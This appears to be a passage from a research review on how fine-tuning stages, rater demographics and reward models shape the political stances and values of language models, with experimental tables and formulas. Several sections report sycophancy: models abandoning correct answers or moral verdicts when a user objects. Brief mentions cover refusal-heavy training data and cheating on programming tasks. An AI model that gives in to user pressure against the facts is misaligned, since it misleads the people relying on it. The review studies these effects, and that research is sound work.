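Bhatia and colleagues combined both methods. They trained each of four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion) separately on two SFT datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5. Alpaca consists of short tasks and answers that text-davinci-003 generated from 175 human-written examples. The 550 test questions cover 11 topics and came from prompts by people in 75 countries. GPT-4o labelled the stance of each reply.

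For each stance, the researchers report how much its share changed over a stage and how early in training the share neared its highest or lowest value. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers by 0.38, and the share was near its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share (+0.01) but raised support by 0.15. Both runs began from the same base model, so the difference must come from the datasets and how the researchers trained on them.

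The stances in the data match these results. Bhatia and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the examples closest in meaning to their test questions. In WildChat, 72.3% were neutral, and in Alpaca, 67% were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. GPT-3.5 had already gone through OpenAI's alignment training, so SFT on WildChat passes on habits that another company's training probably produced. In a checkpoint study of Llama, those habits would appear to come from SFT, even if they first arose during preference optimisation at OpenAI.

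Alpaca's supportive answers are not necessarily left-leaning, since the topics include the death penalty, where support is usually the conservative position. Bhatia and colleagues link the supportive answers to the tendency of machine-written training data to be too agreeable.

### Ordinary preference data

Next, Bhatia and colleagues trained the SFT models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with about 61,000 pairs. They compared three algorithms: DPO; proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF; and simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which resembles DPO but needs no reference model.

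They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drifts". That fits their charts for abortion but is a little too strong for some of their other results. With UltraFeedback, PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 and SimPO raised it by 0.27. SimPO's effect on support for immigration (+0.18) was larger than the effect of SFT on Alpaca.

Still, most shifts were small, perhaps because the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs in the data took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. If raters choose between two neutral answers about immigration because one is better organised, the choice contains little information about which stance on immigration they prefer.

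### When the preferred answer takes the other side

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues made preference data with a clear difference in stance. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics and had a Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each. They always marked the supporting answer as preferred in one version of the data and the opposing answer in the other. The table averages their published results over the topics and shows how much the share of the preferred stance rose.

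| SFT model | Preferred answers | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B, WildChat | Supporting | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Llama-3-3B, WildChat | Opposing | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen-3-4B, WildChat | Supporting | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
| Qwen-3-4B, WildChat | Opposing | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-3B, Alpaca | Supporting | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3-3B, Alpaca | Opposing | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

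After SFT on WildChat, DPO changed stances strongly, SimPO changed them modestly and only towards support, and PPO hardly changed them. After SFT on Alpaca, however, PPO had the largest effect of the three when the preference data favored opposing answers. The claim that PPO preserves what SFT taught holds for only one of the two starting points. The Alpaca figures are less certain, because the paper reports identical shifts for the Llama and Qwen models and at least one set is probably a copying error.

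The algorithms' objectives explain part of this. PPO learns from answers the model writes itself. A model trained on WildChat writes mostly neutral answers, and the reward model has learned only to rank supporting answers against opposing ones, so its scores may do little to move the model away from neutrality. A model trained on Alpaca takes sides more often, so PPO has more partisan answers to learn from. Bhatia and colleagues instead point to PPO's penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts, but the penalty can't explain why PPO had so much more effect after training on Alpaca.

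DPO doesn't need the model to write an opposing answer first, because the data supply one in every pair. With w for the preferred answer, l for the rejected one and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), training minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l))])

Each pair raises the probability of w relative to l, even if the model would almost never write w unprompted. Bhatia and colleagues describe DPO as amplifying a stance the SFT model already takes and moving only partway towards one it lacks. The Qwen results fit that description, but the Llama results after WildChat don't, since DPO raised opposition to abortion by 0.90, close to a complete reversal. Bhatia and colleagues also report that DPO shifted stances less when β was smaller. The formula for the optimum predicts the opposite, so these runs may have stopped well short of the optimum.

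SimPO drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token, written here as a(w) and a(l):

−log σ(β [a(w) − a(l)] − γ)

The term γ sets a target margin between the preferred and rejected answers. With this study's settings (β = 2 and γ = 0.5), a pair reaches the margin when the preferred answer's average log-probability per token is 0.25 higher, so its tokens are typically about 28% more probable. Beyond that point the pair has less influence on training, and Bhatia and colleagues think this is why SimPO's effects are modest. If so, a larger margin should allow larger shifts, but changing γ made little difference.

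The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may more simply explain part of the ranking. DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. The researchers followed recommended settings for each algorithm, so the comparison shows what developers might get in practice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training objectives.

### How the order of stages matters

Liu and colleagues also varied the order of the training stages in their experiments with controlled mixes of two groups' survey answers. Every run began with SFT. Some stopped there, and others continued with DPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above the others.

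All five routes exaggerated the majority in the data, but the two that ended in GRPO exaggerated it least. When nearly all the model's sampled answers choose the same option, their rewards hardly differ, so GRPO gets little training signal. DPO's signal doesn't depend on how varied those answers are. This may be why DPO followed by GRPO exaggerated the majority least, while GRPO followed by DPO exaggerated it strongly.

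The starting point also mattered more for DPO than for SFT. Liu and colleagues made 11 versions of a Llama model whose answers ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mix moved them all to the middle. DPO on a balanced mix left them close to where they had started, and moving the most partisan versions to the middle required data with a clear majority for the other party. This supports the finding that SFT sets a stance and later training tends to keep it, at least when the later data are mixed.

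### Later stages narrow choices

Later stages can have large effects even when they rarely change a stance. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* measures how often a model gives the same answer when many answers are equally good. It uses 4,442 prompts, such as a request for a random popular butterfly. A model counts as biased on a prompt if it gives one answer in more than 65% of 30 attempts. Olmo 3 7B was biased on 17.8% of prompts as a base model, 35.8% after SFT, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

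Most of these preferences depended on the wording. The researchers also placed each question in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They call a bias deep if the same answer recurs across situations and shallow if it doesn't. The share of prompts with a deep bias rose only from 9.8% in the base model to 12.6% in the finished model, while the share with a shallow bias rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. The SFT model's deepest biases matched the base model's top answer 62% of the time, compared with 21% for its shallowest.

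These preferences are about butterflies and numbers, not politics, and the prompts came from Olmo 3's own SFT data, which may exaggerate the importance of SFT. But the steady rise is consistent with earlier evidence that post-training reduces variety.

### Agreement with the user rises at different stages

Studies of sycophancy conflict on which stage matters. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) asked models sycophancy questions from Perez and colleagues at each stage of training. The table shows what percentage of three open models' replies took the user's side, excluding replies without a clear stance.

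| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |

SmolLM3 changed only during SFT, while Olmo 3 changed most during the final reinforcement learning stage, which uses checkable tasks and doesn't target opinions. Yang and colleagues argue that preference optimisation is not the main cause, partly because every SFT model already had at least 85% of the final score. That comparison overstates SFT's effect, because Olmo 3's base model already had 77% of the final score.

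Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about Olmo 3 7B in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. After the model answered factual questions correctly, they had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases after SFT and in 32% after DPO. Yang and colleagues tested pushback on mathematical and medical questions and found a rise of only 3.3 percentage points at the same stage. Which stage seems responsible can therefore depend on the test.

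Blank and colleagues then looked for the cause in the preference data. Users made a factual correction in only 11 examples, and the assistant wrongly gave in to none of them. But in about half the pairs, a large Qwen model had written the preferred answer and a very small one had written the rejected answer. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. A model trained on only these pairs gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

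This weakens the argument that preference data can't change a model's values if the two answers in each pair look alike. Small differences spread over many pairs can add up to a trait that no single pair shows. The contrast between the answers also seems to matter, because SFT on the preferred answers alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO. SimPO and five other methods that use both preferred and rejected answers raised it at least as much as DPO. The weak effect that Bhatia and colleagues found for SimPO on stances may therefore come from their experimental settings. Blank and colleagues didn't test political opinions, so it is unknown whether a political lean can spread in the same way.

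An average can also stay the same while individual answers change. Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 open models through 741 checkpoints in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They gave the model a moral verdict on a short story, such as one about serving peanuts to a friend with a nut allergy, and then had the user disagree. The disagreement made Olmo 3 7B more likely to overturn the verdict, and this added probability rose from 0.24 to 0.59 early in midtraining, when the developers introduced instruction data. Most of the models showed the tendency before SFT.

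However, later training mostly determined which verdicts a model gave up. For Tülu 3 8B, using the DPO checkpoint to predict which verdicts the finished model would give up removed 85% of the remaining error. Using a differently trained model from the same base removed only 19%. Similarly, a stage that barely changes a model's average stance on immigration may still change its answers to particular questions about it.

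### From small open models to commercial ones

The stance experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Bhatia and colleagues used one dataset for each stage. Developers, however, mix many datasets. For example, Olmo 3's SFT data contain 302,406 WildChat examples, about 14% of the total, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Diluting opinionated data does not necessarily remove its influence. When Liu and colleagues added general tasks to the training data, the models still exaggerated the majority opinion.

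Commercial preference training also targets how models handle politics, which UltraFeedback does not. Anthropic deliberately rewards answers that don't reveal a political side over partisan ones. The small effect of ordinary preference data is therefore a poor guide to what such training does. The finding that stances can shift when the preferred and rejected answers clearly differ is probably more relevant.

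*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), an Alignment Forum post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, provides some direct evidence from a commercial pipeline. The team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and applied only SFT. The resulting models behaved much like the released ones on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The team had not expected this and does not claim that it holds for other companies' models. None of the tests measured political opinions.

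Even if SFT causes a trait, the examples responsible can be hard to find. In a follow-up post, Google DeepMind's team reports that removing SFT examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. Blank and colleagues had the same problem with preference data, where filtering out up to 60,000 examples had only a weak effect on sycophancy.

Some behaviour of commercial models doesn't appear at any training stage of open models. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models to confirm everyday choices, such as a name for a cat. Many recent commercial models agreed less often when the user added "right?" than when they asked a neutral question. GPT-6.1 Sol's agreement fell by 28 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 39. None of the checkpoints from four open pipelines showed this drop, and Olmo 3 7B agreed 9 points more often after its final stage.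 Parikh suggests that the commercial models may have gone through a training step that the open recipes lack. If so, open models' checkpoints can't show how that step affects a model's opinions.

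## Whose judgments go into alignment data, and do they explain the shift?

Several groups of people shape the data used to turn a base model into an assistant. Customers and contractors write prompts. Contractors also write example answers and compare the model's answers, and the developer's staff write the instructions that define a good answer. Other models now do part of this work. If an aligned model's opinions came mainly from its raters, a developer could change those opinions by hiring different raters.

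### Who the early raters were

The best-documented raters are the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT. OpenAI hired them through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey, in which 22% (about four people) gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American.

Anthropic surveyed a different kind of workforce for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which describes 324 US crowdworkers who tried to make the company's models say harmful things and chose the more harmful of two answers. Anthropic used their choices to train the model that scored harmlessness.

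| | InstructGPT labellers | Anthropic's red-team workers |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 19 of about 40 | 115 of 324 |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% |
| 65 or older | 0% | 2% |
| White | 32% | 82% |
| College degree | 89% | 64% |

Neither company published anything about its raters' politics, religion or income, which would be more useful for explaining a political lean than age or ethnicity.

The surveys also count each worker equally, although some contributed far more than others. About 50 of Anthropic's red-team workers produced 80% of the attacks, but the survey was anonymous, so nobody can tell which answers came from those 50. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the company's early comparison data. Anthropic chose which of them to keep mainly by how well they wrote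 and how varied their conversations were.

Other early projects took judgments from different groups. The labellers for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project, were more likely to be White and American. *LaMDA* (2022), on an early Google chatbot, reports that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among its raters compared with its users.

Much less is public about today's raters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and notes that as of 2026 no open model has fully open human preference data. Course slides from the pollsters' association AAPOR (2026) list crowdworkers, domain experts, researchers and language models among those who label training data, but don't show how much each contributes to any company's models.

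### What the instructions ask for

Ouyang and colleagues wrote InstructGPT's labelling instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room, so their own preferences shaped the model along with the labellers'. They also chose labellers partly for agreeing with them. Candidates had to flag "sensitive" text, including political text, and rank answers by quality. The soft cutoff was 75% agreement with the researchers on both tasks. A labeller from Manila and one from Ohio who both passed this test may rate answers more alike than their backgrounds suggest.

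Under the published instructions, which come from the final evaluations, labellers should settle borderline cases by imagining which answer they would want from a customer assistant. A labeller who favours closed borders might agree with an essay arguing for them but still rank a summary of both sides higher, because they think a customer assistant shouldn't argue about immigration. The comparison then records the labeller's view of how assistants should behave rather than their opinion on immigration.

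Anthropic gave its early raters more freedom. It told them that lying isn't helpful but otherwise let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) compare RLHF to a survey, because it collects and combines people's judgments, and to content moderation, because it determines what a model may say. They argue that it falls short as a survey because developers tell raters in advance what good behaviour is, filter out or merge their disagreements, and don't clearly define the population the raters represent. They also read OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and conclude that companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge whose values a model reflects.

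Even without instructions, a rating may not reflect a settled preference. In *Measuring human preferences in RLHF is a social science problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish ratings that record genuine preferences from those that record answers from people with no real view, preferences formed during the task, or effects of how the task is set up. If many ratings of political answers are of the last three kinds, they are weak evidence of the raters' politics, but the reward model still learns from them.

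### When models write and judge the answers

Developers can also have a model apply the instructions. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a model judges answers against them, which gives the people who write the list influence that raters would otherwise have. Critics object that this fixes the norms in advance and bypasses human disagreement.

Models also supply example answers and comparisons for training other developers' models. GPT-3.5 wrote answers in WildChat, and GPT-4 made comparisons for Starling's reward model. OpenAI's contractors may therefore have influenced models whose answers they never saw. A survey of such a model's own raters, if it has any, would miss much of the human influence.

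### From a model's opinions back to its raters

The InstructGPT labellers resemble the groups closest to OpenAI's aligned models, but Santurkar and colleagues warned that this does not show that the models took on the labellers' opinions. Their own results give further reasons to doubt that the models did so.

Education is the only trait on which the labellers clearly resemble the people whose opinions the models represent. Most of the labellers had degrees, and the models' answers were closest to those of well-educated Americans. We can't compare income or ideology because the labeller survey has no data on them. Religion seems to be a poor match. The models' answers were closest to those of non-religious people and did not match those of Muslims well, yet the two largest nationalities in the labeller survey were from the Philippines, which is mostly Catholic, and Bangladesh, which is mostly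 Muslim. Santurkar and colleagues compared the models only with people living in the US, so even a match with Asian Americans would be little evidence of a match with labellers in those two countries.

They also link the models' poor match with people over 65 to the lack of labellers that age, but the base models, which were trained without labellers' feedback, matched this group poorly too.

OpenAI's oldest aligned models also don't fit the idea that labellers passed on the outlook of wealthy Americans. Text-davinci-001 was slightly closer to people earning under $30,000 (0.716) than to people earning over $100,000 (0.710), and text-ada-001 was also slightly closer to the lower earners. Only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closer to the higher earners, and it isn't known whether the surveyed labellers worked on those models.

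OpenAI's surveyed labellers were mostly young and mostly not American, while Anthropic's workers were American and mostly over 35. Both companies' models came to express left-leaning views, so age and nationality are unlikely to be the main cause. Education could be, because both groups were more likely than the American public to have degrees. But the companies also had similar goals for their assistants and trained their base models on similar web text, so this comparison can't show that education was the cause.

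At least four other explanations would produce the same match between a model and its raters:

- The instructions may favour certain answers whoever applies them. For example, the InstructGPT guidelines penalise text that denigrates particular groups, and a model could generalise from this to liberal answers on related survey questions.
- The prompts may cover some subjects and not others. InstructGPT's came mostly from OpenAI's customers, who joined through a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees.
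- Example answers may come from an earlier model that already had the lean.
- Preference optimisation may strengthen an answer the base model already favoured, even if raters are evenly divided.

Models' tendency to avoid taking sides is especially hard to attribute to raters' tastes. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024), people rated answers without guidelines on what a good answer was. They gave lower scores to answers with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and lower scores still to refusals. These and other features of style explained only 6% of the variation in scores, so the effect isn't strong. But training on such ratings would discourage these answers, which suggests that the tendency comes from developers' instructions and principles.

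### Do different people prefer different models?

PRISM is the most detailed public record of who prefers which answers. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, had 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. They chose their own topics, though some conversations had to be about their values or something controversial. They saw up to four models' answers to their opening message and rated each on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it.

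The models' rankings changed with the raters and the topic of conversation. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than overall, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of this variation is noise, because even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings.

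Kirk and colleagues then simulated panels that each chose one model for everyone. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the wider population liked less. A panel of 100 American men generally made a worse choice for women and non-binary people than a representative panel of the same size. An all-White panel seemed to do slightly better for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't White, a difference that an average rating would have hidden.

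A developer's choice among finished models can therefore depend on whose ratings it uses. This is weaker evidence about training, because PRISM's participants didn't change the models, and people can prefer a model for its style rather than its opinions. The sample also leans White, Western and educated, and includes only English speakers.

Changing the raters made little difference to InstructGPT's reward models. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained each reward model on data from four of them. The models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. But all the labellers had passed the same screening, and few of the prompts were political.

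### Training on feedback from separate groups

A more direct test is to train copies of one model on different people's ratings. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who judged answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers trained separate versions of seven models on ratings from liberals and conservatives, women and men, and White and Black participants. The versions for each pair of groups differed by 3 to 5 percentage points on toxicity or emotional awareness.

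How the ratings were processed had larger effects. Using every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than using the majority's verdict did. Members of the same group also disagreed widely, so the liberal raters, for example, had no single view for a model to learn. Ali and colleagues did not test the models' political opinions afterwards.

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, did test opinions, but with simulated raters. They used Pew's survey results to generate the raters' preferences between answers to political questions. One copy of each model learned from raters who were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse mix. The table shows how often the two copies then chose different answers to 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly, averaged over five runs.

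| Model | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral, 7B | 12.1% |

In every run, the copy trained mainly on Democrats' preferences gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. If the direction were random, all five runs of a given model would show this result one time in 32. The difference also appeared on subjects left out of training, such as foreign policy, for Qwen and less consistently for the other two models.

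Raters' politics can therefore change a model's opinions when the raters judge political answers directly and the groups are very one-sided. Ordinary preference data rarely meet the first condition, since the two answers in a pair mostly take similar stances. The result also depends on how heavily the developer trains the model. With lighter training, the two copies of Qwen differed on 3.1% of questions and the two copies of Mistral on 3.8%. These differences may be mostly noise, because in another experiment by Törnberg and colleagues, two copies of a smaller Qwen model differed on 3.8% of questions even though both learned from the same mixed population.

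### Do raters' opinions pass through neutral conversations?

Raters might also influence a model's opinions through conversations unrelated to politics, much as sycophancy can spread through many pairs of answers that don't show it. Researchers tested this in a small 2026 experiment with PRISM's unguided conversations. They used DPO to train four copies of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, each on about 600 comparisons by raters from one country (the US, the UK, Chile or Mexico), and then asked the copies questions from GlobalOpinionQA.

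The copies did not take on their raters' national opinions. All four were closer to American and British answers (a similarity of about 0.74) than to Chilean and Mexican ones (0.70 to 0.72). The American and British copies were about 0.02 closer to their own country's answers than to those of the other three on average, while the Chilean and Mexican copies were further from theirs. None of these differences was statistically reliable. The copies also differed slightly in style, with the American copy using more colons, for example. The experiment used such a small model and so few comparisons that it could easily have missed a weak effect, but it does not support the idea that models readily pick up raters' opinions from everyday ratings.

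### Raters can only choose among the answers they see

A diverse panel has little influence if all the answers it compares express the same values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday requests. The researchers had selected the answers to express different values, for example by offering religious or secular comfort to someone who is grieving. People's choices varied widely within every country. But the English answers of 21 leading models were almost all secular and focused on self-expression, and they matched only 41% of the human preferences.

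This uniformity limits what a model can learn from preference data. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. A religious rater would usually have to choose among four secular answers, so the choice would reveal nothing about religion.

The researchers checked this by training Llama models to favour particular values, with GPT-4o in place of human raters. Four methods barely changed the models when the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, even when 21 models supplied the answers. When a single model was told to write four answers together that represented diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

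Zhang and colleagues used this second method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see where they disagree. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had a single judge, so researchers can't tell a minority opinion from a careless rating.

### What a representative panel could change

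Suppose a developer has varied answers and recruits raters from two groups. An answer supporting a policy appeals to 80% of group X and 30% of group Y, and the model starts out evenly split between supporting and opposing the policy. The developer trains a single reward model on the pooled ratings. The table shows the calculated RLHF optimum with a weak penalty (β = 0.1).

| Share of raters from group X | Raters who prefer support | Model's support after training |
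|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% |
| 30% | 45% | 12% |

The panel's make-up can determine which side the model favors. If the population is half X and half Y, recruiting too many people from Y would reverse the model's position, and a representative panel would correct that. But training still amplifies that panel's 55% majority to 88%. If both groups lean the same way, no mix of the two changes which side the model favors.

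PRISM suggests that such disagreement is common. When four models were shown together, even the most popular had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite. Ouyang and colleagues accept that no model can match everyone's preferences. They suggest giving more weight to the people an answer affects most, or training models that can adapt to different groups. The first option would still require someone to decide who those people are and how much extra weight they get.

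Törnberg and colleagues tried a version of the adaptive approach by telling the model during training whether each simulated rater was a Democrat or a Republican. Afterwards, Mistral gave users from the two parties different answers on 19% to 24% of new questions, but the small Qwen model did so on only 3% to 4%. This avoids forcing one average on everyone, but it teaches the model to give people the answers their party prefers.

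## Do reward models carry opinions of their own?

In RLHF, raters influence the language model only through the reward model, which may not score political answers as the raters would. Developers usually make a reward model by copying a pretrained or aligned language model and replacing its final layer, which gives next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single score. They then train it on the raters' comparisons.

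A reward model can pick up a political leaning from these comparisons, and also from pretraining. Most of the comparisons have nothing to do with politics, so to score an answer about immigration, the reward model has to rely partly on what the copied model had already learned.

### Turning scores into survey answers

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on survey questions. A reward model doesn't choose an answer, so Elle paired each question with every possible answer in turn and converted the scores into an opinion distribution:

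share of answer a = e^r(a) / (sum of e^r over all the answers)

If a reward model scores four answers 2, 1, 0 and −1, a softmax converts those scores to shares of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. In theory, RLHF with β = 1 would produce the same shares in a language model that started out giving all four answers equally often.

One advantage of this method is that a reward model can't refuse to answer. However, the spread of the distribution depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling all four scores would raise the first share from 64% to 86% without changing the order of the answers. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) point out in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* that each reward model has its own scale.

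Elle found that the overall match between reward models and people depended mostly on the reward model, ranging from 0.732 to 0.930 for the participants in PRISM. The ranking of groups by how well they matched was more consistent, with an average rank correlation between reward models of 0.67 on OpinionQA. Reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. They also matched people earning under $30,000 well, but matched people with more extreme political views poorly.

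Early base models produced a similar ranking, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues attributed to evenly spread answers. The same may be true here, because a reward model whose scores barely differ between answers gives a nearly uniform distribution. The ranking is therefore only weak evidence that these reward models favour the views of less-educated Southerners. Most reward models also matched the groups less well when the prompt described the group.

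Comparing two full answers avoids the problem of scale, since only which one scores higher matters. For *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write pairs of answers that took opposite positions on World Values Survey items. They gave these to two reward models and four language models acting as judges. Without information about the user, all six models mostly preferred answers that gave God little importance and expressed low national pride and little deference to authority. The models disagreed more about abortion and homosexuality. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models chose the style match more often, by about 33 percentage points on average.

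The wording of the prompt also affects which answer a reward model prefers. Ghazaryan and Dönmez asked reward models which of two situations was more pleasant. A 70-billion-parameter model chose correctly 42% of the time with a generic question and 69% of the time when the prompt asked for a pleasant situation. Averages can also hide opposite leanings. The leading reward models in the study avoided stereotypes about race and religion but preferred stereotypes about gender and occupation.

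### A left lean after training on facts

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair contained a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, such as a call for more regulation of business and a call for less. Three public reward models trained on human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

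Human preferences combine many aims, so the researchers next trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: questions that invite common misconceptions, claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. On each dataset, they trained Pythia base models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Left-leaning statements scored higher than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the lean usually grew with model size. The 12 results are not independent, because all the models belong to one family and scored the same statements.

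Before this training, the researchers searched the datasets for political keywords, read the matches and removed the political examples, which included 35 science questions about climate change. Political examples made up about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1% of each of the others. A separate search with GPT-3.5 also found little political content.

The lean varied by topic. Each number in the table is the general effect of a statement's political side plus the topic's coefficient in the researchers' regression. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns are on different scales, so numbers can only be compared within a column.

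| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

### Facts, style or the pretrained model?

In the models trained on facts, the left lean was more than three times as large on labor unions as on climate change. This suggests that the lean doesn't arise because the facts themselves favour left-leaning positions. If it did, it should be strongest where science bears directly on the dispute, as with climate change, whereas scientific facts can't settle how much power unions should have. The models are also unlikely to have learned these positions directly from the training data, since the political examples were removed.

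The models might instead have learned stylistic cues. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations, for example, a model could learn to penalise both. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simpler model that used only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so style may well explain the lean on that dataset. On the other three datasets, its results were not clearly related to those of the Pythia models.

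Simple word patterns are therefore unlikely to be a general explanation, but a model can also respond to tone, which short sequences of words capture poorly. The test statements may also have differed in tone. A small Gemma model rated the left-leaning statements 81% likely to be liberal on average, but the right-leaning ones only 65% likely to be conservative. Some of the right-leaning statements expressed conservative ideas in language more typical of liberals.

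The lean could also come from Pythia's pretraining corpus, which leans left according to a count by Ceron and colleagues. Larger models may absorb more of that slant. Fulay and colleagues did not isolate this cause. Researchers could test it by repeating the training with the true and false labels swapped. If the lean reversed, it would depend on which positions the model associates with truth, but if it stayed the same, learning to reward truth could not be the cause.

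### Same comparisons, different values

Experiments that vary the underlying model but keep the preference data fixed give more direct evidence that reward models inherit values. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reward models by scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

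The same team examined this difference more systematically in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). They used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (pursuing individual goals) or communion (relationships with others). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

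The difference was moderate. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

The researchers found the same difference in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma base models, before any alignment training. They then trained reward models from the aligned versions of a small Llama and a small Gemma model, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. With a different dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Bhatia and colleagues used preference datasets of about 61,000 comparisons each.

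More training data did not always remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. A Qwen-based reward model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based one at the largest amount of data tested. Another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed widely after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its values too.

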